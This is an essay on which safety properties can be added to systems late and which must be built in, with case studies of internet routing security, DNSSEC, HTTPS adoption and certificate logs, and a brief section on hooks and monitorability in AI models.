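# Which safety properties can be added late and which must be built in

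## What it means to add a safety property late

Retrofitting a safety property means adding it to a system that people already use and depend on. The owner of a finished tower can put a smoke alarm in every flat within weeks, but can rarely add a second staircase. In computer networks, programming languages, aircraft and artificial intelligence, some protections are also much easier to add late than others, and designers usually have to decide what to build in before anyone knows which ones those are.

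A safety property is something a system must always do, or must never do, to keep people safe. For instance, a program must never read memory outside its own data. Designers build a property in by including it in the design before the system is widely used. Anyone who adds it later has to retrofit it and deal with the installed base, which is all the copies already in use and everything that depends on them. The dependants are often harder to deal with than the copies. A programmer can correct a popular program in an afternoon and then learn that other people's programs relied on the incorrect behaviour.

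Many of the protections that people ask for late need a hook, a place in the system where someone can attach a record, a check or a stop. An accountability feature, such as an access log on a hospital's patient records, lets others establish afterwards who did what. An oversight feature lets people see what a system is doing and intervene. A log can record only events that pass a point where a logger can be placed, and a stop button works only if there is something it can interrupt. Both features can therefore be hard to add, even though neither changes what the system is for.

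Engineers can retrofit a safety property in three ways. They can change the system's parts, as when a vendor patches faulty code. They can leave the parts alone and put a layer around them, as when an office places a firewall between its old machines and the internet. Or they can replace the system. Changing the parts requires finding every part that matters. A layer protects only against what has to pass through it. Replacement avoids both problems but is the most expensive option, and the old system stays in use until its last owner gives it up.

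Someone must also be able to make the change happen. A gatekeeper, meaning a party that most users must go through, can impose a change on everyone else. Lawmakers often have that kind of power but grandfather what already exists, exempting it from the new rule.

### How much risk a partial retrofit leaves

Retrofits rarely reach everything. Coverage is the share of the installed base that has a protection, and strength is the share of the harm that the protection prevents where it is present. As a fraction of the harm there was before,

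remaining risk = 1 − coverage × strength

If a protective device has reached 80% of units and prevents 90% of the harm in each, it removes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the harm and leaves 28%. Perfecting the device would only reduce that to 20%, because a fifth of the units would still lack it. Installing the existing version in every unit would reduce it to 10%. At these numbers, extending the device to the remaining units prevents more harm than improving it.

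The formula holds for hazards that strike regardless of protection, as accidental fires more or less do. It doesn't hold for burglars and other attackers who choose their targets. If they can tell which fifth of the installed base is unprotected, and can get what they want there, the remaining risk may be close to 100% however good the protection is elsewhere. The problem is worse in connected systems. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, pointed out that a hostile user who controls one computer in a network may compromise all of it, because the other machines accept its messages as valid. The formula can also understate the remaining risk, though by less, because the last units to get a protection may be the oldest and worst kept, and those account for more than their share of the harm.

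When nobody touches the old units and only new ones carry the protection, everything depends on turnover, the share of the installed base that new units replace each year. With yearly turnover r, the share of the old stock left after t years is (1 − r)^t. At 1% a year, 90% of the old stock is still there after ten years, and half of it after 69. At 25% a year, 6% is left after ten years, and half has gone in under two and a half. Now put a protection of 90% strength into every new unit. After a decade the slow stock still carries 91% of its original risk and the fast stock 15%, and nobody had to do anything clever in the fast case. (The calculation assumes a constant total and owners who retire units at random. Real stocks tend to have a tail of old units that outlive the formula.)

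### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if slow turnover makes it expensive to add safety properties late, designers at the start do not know which ones to build in. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the harms show only once people have deployed a technology at scale and made it part of economic life.

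*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Today the harms are plain, but the car is hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it, and many of them would have to change too.

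Collingridge had given up on prediction, so he worked on keeping technologies correctable. He called a decision easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and can soon be undone. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping options open, making performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment. A hook is a remedy of this sort, because it lets a designer leave a place for a future check before knowing what the check will look for.

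Croy reasonably objects, though, that correctability costs money, and people who cannot predict a harm cannot work out how much to spend on catching it. In 1908, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy answers that ignorance is seldom total. An electric car was also new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast the car's in 1908. Where little is known, Croy would have developers pursue several designs and make sure that some are easy to correct, which seems right. The objection is also much weaker for a hook that costs almost nothing than for expensive forms of correctability.

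### The case for building in early

The doctrine that protection must be built in from the start was unusually firm in computer security. Unless a system is designed for security from the beginning, Anderson wrote, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". He was writing for a panel that had to plan research into computers that people with different security clearances could share. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the machine. The designers of existing systems had never imagined such a user and had built their controls to contain accidents.

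The reason was that protection must be complete. An attacker needs only one gap, and closing every known gap reveals very little about the rest. In Anderson's proposed design, one mechanism checks every reference a program makes to data or to another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system fell well short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software also ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and patches would not make them small enough to analyse and test completely.

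Anderson put prices on the alternatives, for one type of system and in the dollars of 1972:

| Course of action | Cost of the work | Cost for a malicious user to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuild selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild everything | $10 million | "blocked" |

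On these figures, each dollar spent on patching adds one cent to the attacker's costs, and each dollar spent on partial rebuilding adds between 4 and 16 cents. The figures are estimates from a panel that was recommending an expensive research programme, and "blocked" was what the panel hoped for. The second row is backed by stronger evidence from experience. After a successful break-in exercise, the user and the manufacturer of one large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 person-years including testing. A second exercise broke into the repaired system in less than one person-week.

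Even so, Anderson allowed for one kind of retrofit. Many Air Force systems only answered queries, and their users could not write programs. He thought engineers could probably add a checking layer on top of such a system's existing hardware and software, provided that nobody had planted a trap door underneath. The layer could hold because the users had no tools for getting around it. It would be much less effective if they had a programming language.

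Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* drew eight design principles from the field's experience, offering them as warnings rather than absolute rules. The principle of complete mediation bears most directly on retrofitting. It requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and to have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If requests have never carried that information, a checker added later has no source to check. The principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to refuse access unless a rule permits it, is easy to adopt when a system is first built, but switching a running system to it cuts off everyone who relied on the open default.

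Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of a popular late addition, recording break-ins reliably instead of preventing them. This works for a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, because a thief has to damage the cabinet and the next user will notice. A clever attacker inside a computer can undo the damage and erase any record of it that the computer holds. An accountability feature therefore needs its own safety property, which is that the people whose acts it records can never alter the record.

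In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) urge AI researchers to build in safety early. They point out that many early internet protocols were designed without security, and they cite a 1984 report on system safety in aircraft acquisition for the estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. The estimate supports their advice less than it seems to, because some early decisions are easy to reverse. Their model of risk supports it better. They treat risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope, and note that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. A retrofit usually follows a failure that people survived and learned from, so it is no use against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

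In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue to lawmakers that early design choices create path dependency. Their example is the internet, whose security flaws had become "locked in" by the time it was a commercial network. They concede that frontier AI (the most capable general AI models of their time, and the systems built on them) differs from the internet, because developers can test it in isolation and have more control over its deployment. This is a large concession, since control over deployment is most of what a gatekeeper needs.

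### How much more late fixes cost

People who argue for building safety in early often cite how much more a late fix costs. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, reported the highest figure he had seen in print, which was that faults in a program's requirements can cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct in the field as they would have soon after they were introduced. Most such figures go back to Barry Boehm's textbook *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Its best-known graph used data from large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and for the larger projects the relative cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before delivery. Boehm later softened the claim. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, kept the factor of 100 for problems found after delivery but qualified it with "often", and gave a factor nearer 5 for small, noncritical systems.

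Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for evidence that faults take longer to fix the later they are removed, using 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, and did not find it. Developers on these projects logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each fault was introduced and removed. Design faults took a median of 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 13 in system testing. Requirements faults showed the largest increase, from a median of 13 minutes at the first review to 33 in integration testing. At the 90th percentile, they took 42 minutes at review and 126 in system testing, a factor of about three. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The paper also traced earlier citations for the effect. Of the nine sources listed in one report on NASA projects, only Boehm's book used real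 project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

The two sides measured different things. Boehm's sources dealt with large systems from the era of punched cards. In them "cost" sometimes meant effort and sometimes perhaps price, and nobody can recheck the numbers because the data points were never published. Menzies and colleagues measured working minutes on small projects (a median team of six, a median length of about two months) that all used the same disciplined process, and their data end at delivery. They reply that the older studies also showed a steep rise before delivery, so their own data should have shown one. That is a fair answer to the classic curve, but they accept that the effect may still hold for baseline architecture, and give the design of an aircraft carrier as an example.

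Most of this dispute is irrelevant to safety properties. Both sides looked at what it costs a program's makers to correct a fault and bring the program back to what they intended. Adding a property that the design never had changes what the system does for everybody who depends on it, and they bear much of the cost, which a multiplier from defect logs leaves out. The dispute is still useful because both papers cite the same exception, a million-line missile-defence system that Walker Royce described. Design changes there took only about twice the effort of changes to code and tests, and costs rose slowly through the later phases. Boehm and Basili credit the system's architecture, which was designed early and confined most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

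### Early and late in the life of an AI model

For a frontier model, "early" begins with pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from very large amounts of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Shorter stages of post-training then shape that behaviour with example answers, human or automated ratings, and tasks that a program can score. In these stages many models also learn to produce a chain of thought, reasoning text that they write before they answer or act. The developer may then deploy the model on servers it controls, where it can add a new check for every user at once. Or it may publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so that anyone can download, run and alter it and nobody can recall the copies. Developers and their customers also use deployed models to build agents,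 which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Hooks exist at every stage, in the choice of training data, in what the training rewards, in the chain of thought, and in the software that passes an agent's commands to its tools. Together they largely determine the system's monitorability, which is how well observers can tell from the available evidence what it is doing. A developer that runs its own model can add a filter on users' requests the week before release or a year after, but it has to decide whether to keep a subject out of the pretraining data before pretraining begins.

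## Routing security on the internet, which needs every network to take part

The internet carries data in packets, small blocks that travel separately across tens of thousands of independently run networks. The original protocols do not stop a sender from putting somebody else's address on a packet as its source, and they do not ensure that traffic reaches only the rightful holder of its destination address. The lack of these two safety properties causes users a good deal of harm. Engineers described the resulting attacks in the 1980s and have since designed fixes that mostly work, but each fix needs action from thousands of operators, who often gain little by acting alone.

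### Why the designers left accountability out

*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists the seven goals behind the internet's core protocols in order of importance. The first was that communication must continue when parts of the network fail, and the last was that the resources used must be accountable. The protocols came out of a military research programme, and in wartime detailed accounts of resources matter less than getting whatever is available. Clark thought a network designed mainly for commerce would have reversed the order.

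Clark used "accountability" to mean keeping track of who used how much of the network, which is narrower than tracing who attacked whom. Both need somewhere to keep records, but the design's top goal ruled out keeping them in the routers (the machines that pass packets from one network to the next). The designers wanted conversations to survive the loss of a router, so they stored all information about a conversation in the computers at its two ends. As a result, routers can't bill for conversations or detect that one of the computers is misbehaving. In a commentary he added in 2013, Clark wrote that the design has to trust the computers at the ends and offers few ways to discipline them. He also found it odd that the word "security" had not come up in his list.

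Alex McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, told Xconomy that its builders mostly dealt with friendly people and assumed somebody would later learn from their mistakes and build a better network (*What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*). The historian Bradley Fidler considers this account incomplete. The US Defense Department began designing an encrypted network in 1973 and had it running by 1976. In 1983 the military took its own machines off the ARPANET because the growing network looked like a security risk. People in the same department knew how to protect a network, but their work did not reach the civilian protocols in time, so the ignorance that Collingridge described explains only part of the omission.

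By the end of the 1980s, the internet's security problems were public. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-replicating program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026). A few months later, *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (Bellovin, 1989) described flaws that would remain even in correct implementations of the protocols. Many computers decided whether to trust a sender by the packet's source address, which anyone could forge, and routers accepted unauthenticated routing messages.

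Steven Bellovin began worrying about network security at Bell Labs, after a colleague plugged a new workstation into the wrong cable and the workstation took over the local router's address. He reasoned that somebody could do on purpose anything that could happen by accident. *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, published fifteen years after the original paper, explains that he concentrated on protocols because bugs come and go, but a protocol flaw is very hard to fix while staying compatible with systems already in use.

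### False source addresses

Every packet carries a destination address and a source address. Routers read the destination to decide where to send the packet, but the design doesn't require them to check the source. A computer can therefore put any source address on a packet, much as someone can write a stranger's return address on a letter.

The most damaging use of forged source addresses is a reflection attack. The attacker writes the victim's address as the source and sends short queries to servers that give long answers. The servers send their answers to the victim, filling its connection with data it never requested. The long answers multiply the attacker's traffic, and the victim sees only the servers' addresses, which hides where the attack came from.

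Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, set out the standard remedy for forged source addresses, which engineers usually call BCP 38. An internet provider knows which addresses it has given to each customer, so its router can drop any packet from that customer with a different source address. The filter has to sit close to the sender because a network further in carries traffic for many others, and its operator can't easily tell which source addresses belong on a given link. Filtering is relatively easy to retrofit because it requires no change to the packets or to anyone else's equipment.

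*SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) points out the main difficulty, which is that the operator bears the cost of filtering while the benefits go to the rest of the internet. An operator that filters stops its own customers from attacking other networks, but remains just as exposed to attacks from networks that don't filter. *Network protocols and their use* (2019), an article from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, complained that operators were ignoring BCP 38 about as much as they had when it came out.

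If 90% of networks filtered perfectly, the formula for remaining risk would give 10% (coverage of 0.9, strength of 1). That is the risk from an attacker who sends packets from one random network, but an attacker with computers in several networks needs only one that doesn't filter. If the attacker controls computers in 20 networks chosen at random, the chance that all 20 filter is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one lets false addresses out is about 88%. With computers in 50 networks, that chance rises to 99.5%. Even if coverage rose to 99%, the attacker with 50 networks would still succeed about 40% of the time.

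One network without filtering can be enough for an attack. If the servers' answers are 50 times as long as the queries, a single computer sending 1 gigabit of queries per second directs 50 gigabits per second at the victim. Filtering on other networks still helps, because the attacker can't use their computers for this attack and investigators have fewer places to look.

Real coverage is well below 90%. CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego, asks volunteers to run a program that sends packets with false source addresses to its servers, and records which ones arrive. In November 2026, 202 of the 777 networks tested (26%) let at least some false addresses out, according to CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*. That count excludes tests from behind devices, such as home routers, that rewrite source addresses. For IPv6, the newer address format, the figure was 244 of 842 networks (29%).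 The same project estimated about 25% in 2013 (Internet Society, 2013). Its methods have changed since, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign of progress in 13 years.

*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far less filtering than CAIDA does. In January 2026, the study found no outgoing filtering in 85.8% of the older-format (IPv4) networks it tested, and consistent filtering in only 11.0%. Much of the gap comes from how the networks were tested. One method bounces a query off a misconfigured device inside the network. If the query gets out with its false address, the network doesn't filter. If nothing comes back, the network may filter or may contain no such device, so this method can only detect missing filtering. For IPv6, the study had to rely on volunteers' tests, and the share of networks without filtering fell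 to 12.9%. CAIDA's volunteers may be unusually careful, so its 26% could be too low, but 86% is almost certainly too high.

The same survey also complicates the argument about incentives. A network can filter incoming traffic too, dropping packets from outside that carry one of its own addresses as the source. Bellovin suggested this in 1989, and it protects the operator that installs it. Yet Wang and colleagues found no incoming filtering in 66.6% of IPv4 networks. Some operators evidently neglect filters even when they would benefit, presumably because filters take staff time and a wrong one cuts off paying customers. *Martians Among Us* (2025) also found evidence of neglect. Across 84 measurements, a growing share of networks passed on packets whose source addresses are reserved for private use. Such addresses are never valid on the public internet, so any network along the way could drop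 these packets without knowing anything about the sender.

### Routes that networks take on trust

Source filtering concerns where a packet comes from. The packet's route to its destination depends on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. Suppose network d holds a block of addresses and announces it to its neighbours. Each neighbour that accepts the route adds its own number to the front of the path and announces the longer path to its own neighbours, and so on across the internet. A network that receives several routes to d picks one. It usually prefers a route through a customer, who pays for the traffic, then one through a peer, who carries it free, and then one through a provider, whom it has to pay. Among equally preferred routes, it takes the shortest. Its traffic to d then flows along the chosen path in the opposite direction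 to the announcements.

BGP doesn't stop a network from announcing a block of addresses that it doesn't hold. Networks that believe the announcement send their traffic to the wrong place, where somebody can read, alter or discard it. In the best-known accident, which engineers call AS 7007 after the number of the network responsible, an internet provider announced that it had the best routes to most of the internet. The provider switched off the router, but routes across the world took more than four hours to stabilize. Bellovin also reported that spammers had begun to steal routes briefly, send their mail and withdraw the announcement before anyone could trace them.

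Checking that a message really came from the neighbour that seems to have sent it doesn't help much, because the neighbour may be "deceived rather than dishonest", as Bellovin put it, and may pass on false information from a distant network. In his slides for a talk, *Internet Security*, he wrote that two parties can add encryption to an existing connection between them, but protection is much harder to add when many parties are involved, as in BGP, where every network has to trust data from remote ones.

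The first large retrofit is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses signs a record that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks download these records and reject any announcement of the block that starts from a different network. This stops a network from claiming to be the origin of somebody else's addresses, whether by mistake or on purpose. RPKI needs no change to BGP's messages, and routers don't have to do any cryptography while they exchange routes.

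A signed record lets networks verify only the origin of a path. If network m is the attacker, it can announce the path "m, d", falsely claiming a direct connection to d. The announcement passes the check because the origin is correct, and traffic for d then goes to m.

RPKI also depends on two separate groups of people. Holders of addresses have to sign, and networks have to check. Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI had only recently reached 50% coverage by October 2026, which presumably refers to signing. A count of signatures doesn't reveal how many networks reject false routes, and a signature that nobody checks protects nobody. If half of all blocks had signatures and a third of networks checked them, direct protection would extend to only about a sixth of the possible pairings of sender and destination. (The real effect can be larger, because networks that don't check may sit behind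 others that do. It can also be smaller, because a network that checks may hand its traffic to one that doesn't.)

Checking the whole path is harder. Under BGPsec, every network that passes on a route adds a signature, so the receiver can confirm each step. This makes messages longer and requires routers to do cryptographic work. If one network on the path hasn't adopted BGPsec, the route reverts to ordinary BGP and loses its protection.

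Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is a lighter scheme, in which each network publishes a signed list of its providers. If d's list doesn't include m, then m's own providers and peers can reject the path "m, d" as false. Network d benefits as soon as some of those networks check, even if most other networks haven't adopted ASPA. An attacker may still be able to invent a longer path that doesn't contradict any published list.

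### What path checking achieves while only some networks use it

Networks that adopt path checking early still have to accept unprotected routes, or they lose contact with every network that hasn't adopted it. To measure how much protection is left, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks and their links as of September 2012. In each attack, one network m used ordinary BGP to announce the false path "m, d" to a destination d, and they counted how many networks still chose a true route to d. They assumed that every network already checked origins, so any improvement would come from checking paths.

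With origin checking but no path checking, at least 60% of networks chose the true route on average. Origin checking helps because the attacker has to include the true destination in the false path, which makes the path one step longer, and many networks choose the shorter route.

The benefit of checking paths as well as origins depends on how operators weigh security against money and path length. The study drew on a survey that asked 100 operators where they would rank security, and 29 gave no answer. The table shows the other answers beside the simulation's results. The middle column gives the most that any deployment could achieve. The last column gives the gain over origin checking when roughly half of all networks check paths and the targets are 17 large content companies.

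| Where operators rank security | Operators who would do so | Highest possible share of networks choosing the true route | Gain for content companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above cost and path length | 10% | about 100% | at least 26 points |
| Below cost, above path length | 20% | 89% | at least 9.4 points |
| Below both | 41% | 75% | at least 4 points |

The most popular policy is therefore the one under which path checking achieves least, because of downgrade attacks, in which a network gives up a protected route for a false, unprotected one. Lychev and colleagues give the example of a web-hosting company that normally reaches Level 3, a very large carrier, by a fully protected route through a provider. During an attack, a peer passes on an unprotected route based on the attacker's false claim that it connects directly to Level 3. The company can't tell that the route is false, and it pays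 for traffic through its provider but not through its peer, so it switches unless it ranks security above cost. The largest carriers were the hardest to protect, because most networks reach them through providers and so have the most reason to switch. When all 13 of the largest carriers checked paths, along with the small networks that depend on them (about a fifth of the internet), the average gain for those networks was under 0.2 points at the two lower rankings of security.

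Ranking security first prevents these downgrades but can hurt networks that have not adopted path checking. In one simulated case, a Polish provider had a three-step true route to the music service Pandora and ignored a five-step false one. When its own provider adopted path checking and switched to a longer, protected route, the Polish provider's true route grew to six steps. The Polish provider had not adopted path checking, so it chose the shorter false route. Only ranking security below both cost and path length guarantees that additional adopters never make anybody worse off.

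The simulation generously assumed that all adopters rank security the same way. If they don't, the study shows, routes can get stuck in an unintended state after a link fails and recovers. The simulation also assumed universal origin checking, which is still a long way off. Its map missed many links between peers, but adding more than 550,000 possible ones barely changed the results. The finding about downgrades would probably hold on a different map too, because it follows from having to accept insecure routes alongside secure ones.

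### Signed domain names

The Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has a similar weakness. Bellovin (2004), in *TCP/IP Security Retrospective*, warned that attackers could abuse it to redirect traffic to their own machines. A set of extensions called DNSSEC lets the owner of a domain sign its records. Each domain certifies the keys of the domains directly below it, starting from a single root. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can then check the signatures and discard forged answers.

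Engineers introduced the current version of DNSSEC in 2005. Bucknall and colleagues estimate that adoption was still below 10% in 2026, and attribute this partly to a collective action problem. As with RPKI, signing and checking are of little use without each other. If 5% of names are signed, an operator who turns on checking gains protection only for those names. The operator also takes on a new risk, because when a domain's owner makes a mistake with the signatures, the resolver silently discards the genuine answer, and its users can't reach a site that still works for users whose resolvers don't check.

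Some operators also resisted DNSSEC because it let outsiders list all the names in a domain. APNIC observed in 2019 that most people don't turn on DNSSEC checking even when they have the tools, and that the certificates behind web encryption had become the main basis of trust. Browsers can already detect an impostor site by its certificate, so DNSSEC adds less protection, at least on the web.

### What has moved operators

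Advice and publicity have had modest effects. MANRS, an industry initiative for routing security, recommends source filtering to its members, but according to Wang and colleagues only 1.6% of networks belong to it, and not all of those follow the recommendation. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, tried various ways to persuade operators to fix networks that had failed CAIDA's test. They got 352 blocks of addresses fixed and found about ten times as many that remained unfixed. CAIDA also sends lists of failing networks to operators' mailing lists every month. One North American network, ACS-INTERNET, first failed in September 2016 and was still failing in CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025). CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) listed it as fixed, nine and a half years after it first failed.

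Origin checking has a better mechanism, because large carriers can do much of the checking for other networks. About 85% of the networks in Lychev and colleagues' map are stubs, which carry only their own traffic and largely depend on the routes their providers pass on. If the providers reject a false route, the stubs never receive it. In 2019, AT&T began rejecting routes from its peers that contradicted a signed record, and other large carriers followed over the next few years. This also gave address holders a better reason to sign. These carriers are limited gatekeepers, since they can protect their customers from a false origin but can't make other networks check.

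Incoming source filters are also easier to spread where a few companies run most of the network. In South Korea, 73.9% of the address blocks that Wang and colleagues tested had these filters, against 24.7% in the United States. Two companies, Korea Telecom and SK Broadband, account for about three-quarters of the Korean blocks and filter more than 90% of their own, so their decisions alone covered most of the blocks tested in the country.

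Governments have also started to press networks to improve routing security. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that broadband providers draw up plans for securing their routes, and that the largest report on their progress. APNIC suggested making operators liable for attacks they could have filtered, or writing a duty to filter into their insurance. Liability seems better suited to outgoing source filters than to origin checks, because it would put the cost of an attack on the network that let out packets with false source addresses, which is also best placed to stop them.

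## Web encryption and certificate logs, which a few browser makers could impose

Browsers fetch web pages with the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which has no built-in encryption. Without encryption, anyone who runs a network between a reader and a website can read the page, copy a password or rewrite the text. Engineers added an encrypted version, HTTPS, after the web was in wide use, and almost all page loads now use it. The packets still cross networks that mostly accept each other's routes without verifying them. Encryption spread much further than routing security because only the two computers exchanging data have to support it, and because nearly everyone reaches the web through a browser from one of a few companies.

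### A layer between two computers

Netscape, which made an early browser, developed the Secure Sockets Layer in the mid-1990s. The internet's main standards body renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) and published it in 1999. The standard for running HTTP over it followed in 2000, as Bucknall and colleagues recount.

TLS sits between HTTP and the protocols that carry packets. When a browser connects, the server sends a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. An organisation called a certificate authority signs it after checking who controls the domain. The browser confirms that the signature traces back to an authority on its maker's list, and the server proves that it holds the matching private key. The two computers then agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they exchange. HTTP doesn't change, and routers handle the encrypted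 packets like any others. Somebody who hijacks the route can still cut the connection, but can't read it or impersonate the site without a certificate in its name.

A site that turned on HTTPS could therefore protect its visitors at once, whatever other sites did. It could also keep answering plain HTTP for old browsers, which made the change easy but left a security gap. If a browser tries HTTP first, an attacker can answer the unprotected request before the site can redirect the visitor to HTTPS.

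### Why sites took so long, and what changed

For years, sites used HTTPS mainly for payments, where the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues report that as late as 2017, half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default and most smaller ones didn't support HTTPS at all. Certificates often cost money, and installing one took manual work that even specialists found confusing. The site's owner bore the expense and did the work, while most of the benefit went to visitors, who rarely noticed when encryption was missing.

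Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, removed most of the expense and work of getting a certificate. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) repeats the question its founders asked when they announced it in November 2014: if every browser and server already supports encryption, why isn't everyone using it? Let's Encrypt's certificates are free, and the process is automated. A program on the site's server asks for a certificate, Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, and the program puts that value at an agreed place on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it issues the certificate. The same program later renews it.

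Browsers and phones already in use don't have a new authority on their lists. IdenTrust, an established authority, solved this problem for Let's Encrypt by signing its issuing certificate with a key that existing devices accepted. ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, says it could not have launched otherwise. Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018. Squarespace and Shopify, which host large numbers of sites, helped by turning on certificates for their customers. By November 2026 Let's Encrypt served more than 750 million websites.

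Browser makers meanwhile began to label HTTP pages "Not Secure", and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes overlapped, so the adoption curve doesn't show how much each one contributed. The federal rule covered few sites directly. Free certificates probably mattered most, partly because they made the warnings reasonable. Before then, small sites such as a village football club's would have needed money and a weekend of work to avoid a warning.

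*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from about 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Firefox's figures are lower. ISRG reports that HTTPS rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years and hasn't moved since, while the United States is close to 95%. ISRG suspects that much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to organisations' internal sites, but says it doesn't really know.

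Chrome's data support that guess. When Thompson and colleagues excluded private sites, the share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Certificates are hard to get for private sites because a certificate ties a key to a name that one party controls. Home routers all over the world share the address 192.168.0.1, so no authority can certify that it belongs to any one of their owners.

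Even when 99% of page loads are secure, a determined attacker has plenty of chances, since one insecure load is enough to insert malicious code. If the insecure 1% were spread at random, someone who opened 100 pages would have a 63% chance of loading at least one insecurely. "Not Secure" labels don't help much. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, point out that people overlook the label, that it never appears on pages that redirect immediately, and that it appears only after the browser has sent the user's data.

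In October 2026 Google finished changing Chrome's default so that the browser asks permission before it opens an insecure connection to a public site. In 2015 such a prompt would have interrupted more than half of all browsing, and users would have learned to click through it or switched browsers. In a trial before the change, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Google could impose the stricter rule only because milder measures had already moved nearly everyone to encrypted connections.

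### Any authority could vouch for any site

Encryption is of little use if the browser sets it up with an impostor, and the certificates meant to prevent this had a serious weakness. A browser accepts a certificate for almost any site from any authority on its list. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts 43 owners of certificate authorities on Chrome's list. A bank that chooses the most careful of them can still be impersonated if one of the other 42 is careless. Suppose each had an independent 1% chance per year of a break-in that let somebody forge certificates. The chance of at least one such break-in per year would be 1 − 0.99^43, or about 35%.

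In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered all of Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed in July, cancelled the false certificates it could find and told nobody. Meanwhile, someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The certificate was discovered at the end of August, some seven weeks after it was issued, when an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Google had written the correct keys for its own sites into Chrome, so the browser detected the mismatch. Owners of other sites had no such protection and no way to learn that a certificate in their name existed. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within a month.

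### How a certificate gets into a public log

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a remedy called Certificate Transparency in 2013. It leaves the certificate authorities' powers unchanged but makes public how they use them. Several organisations run logs, which are open lists of certificates. A log's operator can add entries but can't remove any without detection.

Before an authority issues a certificate, it submits a draft to two or more logs. Each log checks that the draft comes from a recognised authority and returns a signed receipt, which commits the operator to adding the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The authority copies the receipts into the finished certificate. When a browser connects to the site, it checks the receipts against its maker's list of approved logs and refuses the connection if there are too few. Chrome requires receipts from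 at least two log operators. Site owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates the owners never requested.

The receipts are inside the certificate, so web servers did not need to change. This was possible because the certificate format already had a field for extensions, which its designers had included without knowing how later engineers would use it.

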